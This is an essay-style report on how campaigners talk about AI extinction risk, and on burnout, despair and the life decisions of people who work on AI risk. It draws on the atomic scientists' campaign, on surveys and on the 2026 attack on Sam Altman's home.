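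The best evidence for this approach comes from politicians rather than the public. Gabriel Alfour works at ControlAI, a campaign group whose advisers told it to stick to current issues. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the group ignored them, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and persuaded 112 to support a campaign about extinction and binding regulation. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the lawmakers gave their support publicly. But lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be unusually open to the subject, and nobody briefed a comparable group about jobs instead.

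Speaking frankly about extinction can also win support from people who doubt it. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, includes an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. He is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration.

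Campaigners who prefer to start with nearer harms usually accept that extinction is the greatest danger, but they think a law needs many supporters, and that people will support it because of something they already care about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a scandal about chatbots and teenagers could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help control much more dangerous systems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of a teenager, Molly Russell, helped bring about the law, and ministers have since extended it well beyond the original problem.

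Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives another reason to build a broad movement first, which is the risk of violence. After an attack on Sam Altman's home, it argued that the alarm had gone out before there was a coalition to turn people's anger into politics. A single attack can't show how warnings usually affect people, but experiments can't rule out a risk of violence either. If warnings made one listener in a million violent, a trial with 3,000 people would almost certainly miss it.

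The nearer-harms strategy is weakest at the step from a small reform to a large one. Residents who defeat a data centre have got what they wanted and have no obvious reason to take up the issue of superintelligence. Parents may be content with an age limit on chatbots. Trippenbach's team admits that the reforms could stall in this way, and nobody has followed people who joined over a local harm to see whether they later came to care about extinction.

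The two strategies conflict less if campaigners use them with different audiences. The post that argues against opening with extinction also praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians, and the Engagious script covered jobs and children before catastrophe. The experiments give some reason to begin with a nearer harm with the general public, but no good reason to leave extinction out.

Some critics would leave existential risk out of messages about AI because they think it is speculative. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that fearmongering about existential risks was not constructive and that people should talk about actual risks instead. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence gets while existing systems urgently need regulation.

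These critics also argue that AI companies benefit from such warnings. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who delayed regulation by calling for more research, and argues that AI companies flood the debate with future risks instead. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. A warning can help a company's sales and still be sincere and true. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Senior employees probably also have the most money at stake, so a suspicious reader could still doubt their sincerity.

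Message tests cannot resolve this last disagreement because they do not measure the chance of extinction. If that chance is negligible, campaigners should not warn the public about it, however well the warning works, but if it is one in ten, the public has a strong claim to know even if the warning persuades hardly anyone.

### Choosing a message for its effect

Between its two rounds of focus groups, Engagious dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, because users didn't think it was making them dumber, and replaced it with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored better. The dials measured how people reacted to each claim, not whether it was true. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to this approach in *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, where he asks whether opponents of AI hold a consistent position or just promote "whatever concerns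 they think will sway the public" at the time.

Choosing which true thing to say first can be honest. A doctor who wants a smoker to quit may start with the cost of cigarettes because the patient is short of money. Suppose Anna, a campaigner, thinks extinction is the greatest danger from AI but also thinks chatbots are hurting children. She can campaign about children in good conscience, as long as she answers honestly when asked what worries her most. If she campaigns against a data centre's water use while privately thinking it trivial, she is deceiving her neighbours. She would also mislead them if she promoted a bill as protection for children when its main purpose was to stop superintelligence, because they could not judge the bill without knowing what it was for.

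Overstating the danger is dishonest too. Jacob Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) warns that people who repeat such a statement tend to turn it into a deadline. Soares can honestly use the title of his book because he believes it. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, can honestly say that it might happen, but that figure alone would not justify saying that it will.

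Anyone sure enough of their cause could defend a misleading message by pointing to the lives it might save. Someone worried about extinction could argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk would save many lives on average, and an executive could argue that slowing AI down would delay cures for cancer. Misleading messages are also especially risky on this subject because most people cannot check an argument about superintelligence for themselves. They have to decide whether to trust the person making it, and one exposed exaggeration could discredit the true warnings too.

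It is not known how much trust a campaigner would lose, or whether listeners can tell when a message has been softened, as Soares claims. Researchers could test both by inviting people to sign a petition about chatbots and children, telling a random half that the organisers' main aim was to prevent human extinction, and then counting how many in each half asked to take their names off.

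## People who gave their working lives to a threat

People who campaign against a catastrophe live with it for far longer than their audiences do. Most of what we know about campaigners comes from histories, interviews, forum posts and small surveys, which over-represent people who stayed in the work or chose to speak about it. People who quit rarely appear in these sources, whether they left in despair or for a better job. The sources also lack a comparison group of equally worried people who never joined.

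### The atomic scientists' campaign

After the bombing of Hiroshima, many scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, began campaigning for international control of atomic energy. Boyer (1998) describes in *Fallout* how they set out to frighten the public, reasoning that enough fear would produce a mass demand to abolish the weapons. One Manhattan Project veteran said in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" could rally opinion. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science along the way.

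The scientists were frightened too. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, began a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you" and added that every scientist he knew was afraid. A Chicago radio programme described the city closed for good after an atomic attack, with its dead unburied. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* described an imaginary radioactive mist over New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing.

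Some of their contemporaries thought this was a mistake. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what countries could achieve by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that the louder the scientists shouted, the less people would hear. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1947 that fear was "an unreliable ally", though Boyer notes that Lilienthal had tactical reasons to stress the benefits of atomic energy.

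Thousands of Americans studied the proposals and wrote to Congress. In Boyer's view they achieved practically nothing, apart from a 1946 law that created the appearance of civilian control. By 1947 many of the scientists were exhausted by speaking and writing and demoralised by failure, and began to drift away. Some went back to weapons research. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, later joked that their feet had begun to itch after six months of freedom and that the work was "just too exciting" to resist. His joke was unfair to the many who weren't entirely free to refuse government-sponsored work.

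The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. When President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb a few months later, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Boyer argues that the scientists' campaign had helped to create this support. The scientists had convinced Americans that the bomb was terrible, but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it, so Americans looked for safety in having more and bigger bombs than anyone else. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the campaigners, reached a similar conclusion in 1951, writing that the scientists had left the public "half-educated".

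Boyer says only that this was "probably" the campaign's main effect, and it would be hard to prove more. The Soviet test, the Korean War and the anti-communism of the period would have frightened Americans even if the scientists had kept quiet. Boyer also wrote his essay with a purpose. In the 1980s, a talk by Helen Caldicott had reminded him of boyhood sermons about hell, which brought sinners forward in tears and left them cynical and resentful later. But the mechanism he describes is plausible, because frightened people want protection, and a bigger arsenal can look as protective as a treaty.

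In the same book, Boyer also credits public fear with a crucial role in the 1963 treaty that moved American, Soviet and British nuclear tests underground. From 1954, the public learned that hydrogen bomb tests were spreading radioactive material around the world, some of which ended up in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Activist groups mobilised the resulting fears.

Two differences may explain why this campaign succeeded. The contamination was already happening, so nobody had to imagine a war. Governments could also adopt the remedy without giving up any weapons, which made it easier to win but limited what it achieved. The superpowers went on testing underground, and the public lost interest in the arms race for more than a decade.

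### How long campaigners last

Antinuclear activism in America came in waves in the late 1940s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s, and each lasted only a few years. Burnout is only one reason people leave. Boyer thinks President Reagan's 1983 proposal for a shield against nuclear missiles undercut the campaign for a nuclear freeze. From attendance alone, an organiser could not have told whether a volunteer had burned out or had stopped coming because she believed in the shield.

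Good numbers on burnout in the antinuclear and climate movements are scarce. The 1980s surveys of activists and the 2025 Spanish survey mostly missed people who had already left, so they can't show how many burned out. The German study that followed young peace activists into their thirties is less affected by this problem, because participants could stay in it after they stopped campaigning.

Institutions have lasted longer than individual campaigners. The Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, both founded in 1945, were still operating long after most of their founders' colleagues had gone back to physics.

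### Strain among people who work on AI risk

The best figures on people who work on AI risk come from a small survey that Spencer Greenberg, who runs a self-improvement website, described in a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years. They worked on existential risk, animal welfare or related causes, so the results are not limited to AI risk.

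Few of them seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But the typical respondent ticked six psychological difficulties on a list, 52 percent said such difficulties harmed their productivity at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work (68 percent), followed by feeling like an impostor (60 percent), burnout (59 percent), guilt (56 percent) and anxiety or worry (54 percent). *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists less common ones, including hopelessness or depression (29 percent) and fear of death (22 percent).

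People with the most to complain about may have been the most likely to answer the survey, and people who had already left were probably missing. Even without these biases, a sample of about 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The order of the complaints is more informative than how common each one was. About three times as many people had trouble switching off as were afraid of death, which looks more like overwork than dread.

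One commenter on the post asked whether this was anything more than the usual strain of ambitious young people in insecure jobs, and used a chatbot to find comparable figures for academics:

| Difficulty | Survey of people working on existential risk and similar causes | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |
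| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% of PhD students in an Australian study often did |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |

The questions differ, so the table can't show which group is worse off. Someone who ticks "hopelessness" on a list may be far from clinical depression. The table does show that high figures alone are not evidence that the harm comes from thinking about extinction.

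Another commenter replied that AI safety has plenty of money and fewer of academia's problems, so similar distress must come from the subject itself. The first commenter answered with figures on job security. Self-described AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers, according to a 2025 estimate. Training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 11 percent went on to do another. MATS, one of the main programmes, recently accepted 4 to 7 percent of applicants.

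The figures on job security are good evidence that insecure work explains much of the strain. The subject of the work could still have an effect, and a survey could test for one by comparing people with permanent and temporary jobs. If those with permanent jobs slept well, longer contracts would be the remedy. Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026) reported record burnout among technology workers in general, though its survey is only in its second year.

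### Despair and purpose

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, said she felt a high when she first came to believe in existential risks. She had learned something that seemed important and true, and she had a chance to work on it while few others took it seriously. Therapists who mostly treat people in this line of work told her this is common. Greenberg said that special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive in itself, and that a shared cause gives people a community.

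The same therapists say that people often then enter a constant low-level state of emergency, in which they can't slow down and compulsively check the news. After some years this can turn into cycles of frantic work and collapse. One survey respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" because the need is effectively unlimited.

Greenberg compared the news-checking to the habits of a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. Repeated exposure usually reduces a fear, but this friend studies the weather before every flight and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns that flying is safe only for people who check the weather. Similarly, someone who reads every post about a new AI model never finds out that skipping most of them would have been just as safe. Greenberg gets his own news from a service that sends one story a day.

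Julian, who wrote the post on mental health, described nail-biting anxiety about AI risk and told readers who felt the same that they were not alone. A commenter who had been campaigning outside the main centres of AI safety work said the people around them showed little understanding. The commenter advised anyone in that position to call their representatives every month or two, delete Twitter and otherwise try not to think about it. Another commenter, who had worked on safety in a different industry, remembered regular meetings where people from rival organisations worked through the same problems, and said these also gave emotional support, though that was not their purpose.

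Such accounts come from people who wanted to talk about strain, and that strain also depends on the people around them. The post *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, a workplace shared by many AI safety organisations, where its writer spent the summer of 2026. Someone surrounded by worried colleagues has people to talk to, but may also hear about little besides the threat.

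Émile Torres, who writes on the history of ideas about human extinction, would see these feelings as part of a wider "existential mood". In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) uses this term for a public mood that arises from the answers people take for granted to questions such as whether humanity can die out, how likely that is and how soon it could happen. For most of Western history, Torres argues, nearly everyone assumed that humanity was indestructible. That changed in the nineteenth century, especially after physicists worked out in the 1850s that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable. Torres's title comes from a remark that a political scientist made to Torres in about 2017, well before chatbots were widely known.

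Torres doesn't offer a way to measure a mood, so we can't tell how many people share one. The Victorians were gloomy about an end so remote that it gave no one a reason to change jobs, whereas someone who expects extinction within ten years has to decide whether to finish a degree.

### Careers, pensions and children

People who believe a catastrophe is near may change their plans because the change makes sense if they are right, or because they are too upset to think clearly. An observer may not be able to tell which. Ruth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five both when she was calm and when she was distressed, so if she stopped paying into her pension after a sleepless night, distress would be the more likely cause.

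The pension also shows how to check whether a decision follows from a belief. Suppose Ruth's employer matches every £100 she pays in, and a catastrophe would make the money worthless. If the chance of catastrophe is one in five, the £200 is worth £160 on average, even before any growth, so she should keep paying. She would expect to lose money only if she thought the chance was above one in two. Someone who puts the chance at 90 percent could therefore sensibly stop saving, but they should be very sure of that number, because being wrong would leave them poor at seventy.

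Changing career to work on a threat is easier to justify at low odds of catastrophe than only preparing for it, because the aim is to reduce the danger for everyone. It can still be a bad decision for a particular person. A student who leaves university for a three-month fellowship gives up a degree to compete with many others for jobs, and may do more good by finishing first. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its former fellows are still in AI safety, which suggests that the change lasts for most people, though many of them may be moving between temporary posts.

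Deciding whether to have children is the hardest case. In the nuclear and climate surveys, some young people said they were hesitant to have children because of the future those children would face. Rodriguez said some people in her field were wondering whether to delay having children, or not have them at all, for a different reason, which was that the next few years might be the most important of their careers. That follows from their belief in the threat if their work really matters that much, but guilt can lead to the same kind of conclusion. The choice may also be irreversible, so a frantic period is a poor time to make it.

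There seems to be no survey of how many people have changed their savings, studies or family plans because of AI risk. Publicly reported cases, such as the AI researchers who told Jacob Coxon they had looked at rural property, are probably unusual, because people who thought about the risk and carried on as before are unlikely to make the news.

### What therapists report

*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects reports of clients who bring worries about AI to therapy. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told *The New York Times* that she now regularly hears such worries at work, even from clients outside the technology industry, and that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread" and describes it as not knowing whether a new advance will help or hurt. Neither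 gives figures, and a Silicon Valley practice is a poor basis for estimating how common these worries are elsewhere.

These phrases also leave it unclear what the clients are afraid of. An "existential threat" may mean the end of humanity, or the end of a career that gave someone's life its meaning. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) reports that about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety. Thriveworks sells therapy, so it benefits if people think their worries need treatment. The article mentions existential dread, but most of the worries it lists are about jobs, privacy, faked images, scams and unwanted features in apps, so it can't be used to estimate how many people are distressed about extinction.

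One standard method in cognitive behavioural therapy may not help clients who do fear extinction. The therapist often asks an anxious person to weigh the evidence for the thing they fear, and many people then find that it is less likely than it felt. Greenberg said that this is unhelpful for people who have already studied the arguments about existential risk and still think the danger is real. He suggested working on what the anxiety does to them. The advice seems sound for an AI researcher, but less so for someone who has only seen a few alarming videos and might feel much better after learning how much experts disagree.

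### An attack in San Francisco

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with an incendiary device. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to kill Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to the complaint, he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he had written about "our impending extinction".

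He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said in July that he had been in acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both accounts of his motive could be partly true. The content of psychosis often comes from the news, and a man with the same illness in 1983 might have written about missiles. Tens of millions of Americans think AI may well destroy humanity, and almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the belief by itself is a very poor predictor of violence.

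Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups said the accused man had never been a member. But PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, a Colorado television station, Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he learned that it would.

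A ban on violent talk is sensible, and it protected the forum. But it also meant that he stopped posting in one of the places where people who shared his fear could have argued with him or noticed that he was unwell. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told CNN that the group exists to give people a peaceful and democratic way to act on their concerns. A group that does this well will attract frightened people, so its moderators need to know what to do when one of them asks a question like that.

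### What the fear achieved

Fear clearly helped to start this work. Urey and his colleagues wrote and lectured because they were afraid, and they founded organisations that still exist. Fear has been less effective at keeping people going. The atomic scientists were worn out within two years, and the boom-and-bust cycles that therapists describe are similar but on a smaller scale. People who keep going tend to describe other motives as well, such as meaning, company and, for Tyler and McGraw's antinuclear activists, moral duty.

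It is harder to say whether the fear prevents more work than it motivates. Julian asked an AI model to estimate how much output the AI safety field loses to poor mental health, and got an answer of 6 to 7 percent. This is little better than a guess, and a commenter pointed out that it counts only the losses, when the belief that makes people anxious also persuades them to change careers and work hard. Greenberg would reply that fear is a poor motivator even for someone who cares only about results, just as an athlete who trained at full effort every day would end up injured.

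The most serious charge is that fear has led people to speed up the technology they were afraid of. There is a precedent in the history of the bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so he helped write the letter from Albert Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility. Germany never came close to building one, and by 1945 Szilard was trying to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japanese cities.

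Coxon made a similar charge against OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned, and some people at Anthropic do build AI while believing it could kill everyone. Their usual defence is that others will build it anyway, so it is better for careful people to lead. The argument isn't foolish, and neither was Szilard's, since nobody outside Germany could be sure how far its scientists had got. But it depends on a guess about rivals, and frightened people tend to overestimate their rivals' progress. It also becomes more persuasive as companies act on it, because each company's speed gives the others a reason to hurry.

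Fear is also rarely the only motive. Groves thought that the physicists went back to the laboratories because the work was exciting, and AI research is exciting and very well paid. One way to tell the motives apart is to see what people do when the reason for their fear goes away. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed until theirs was finished.
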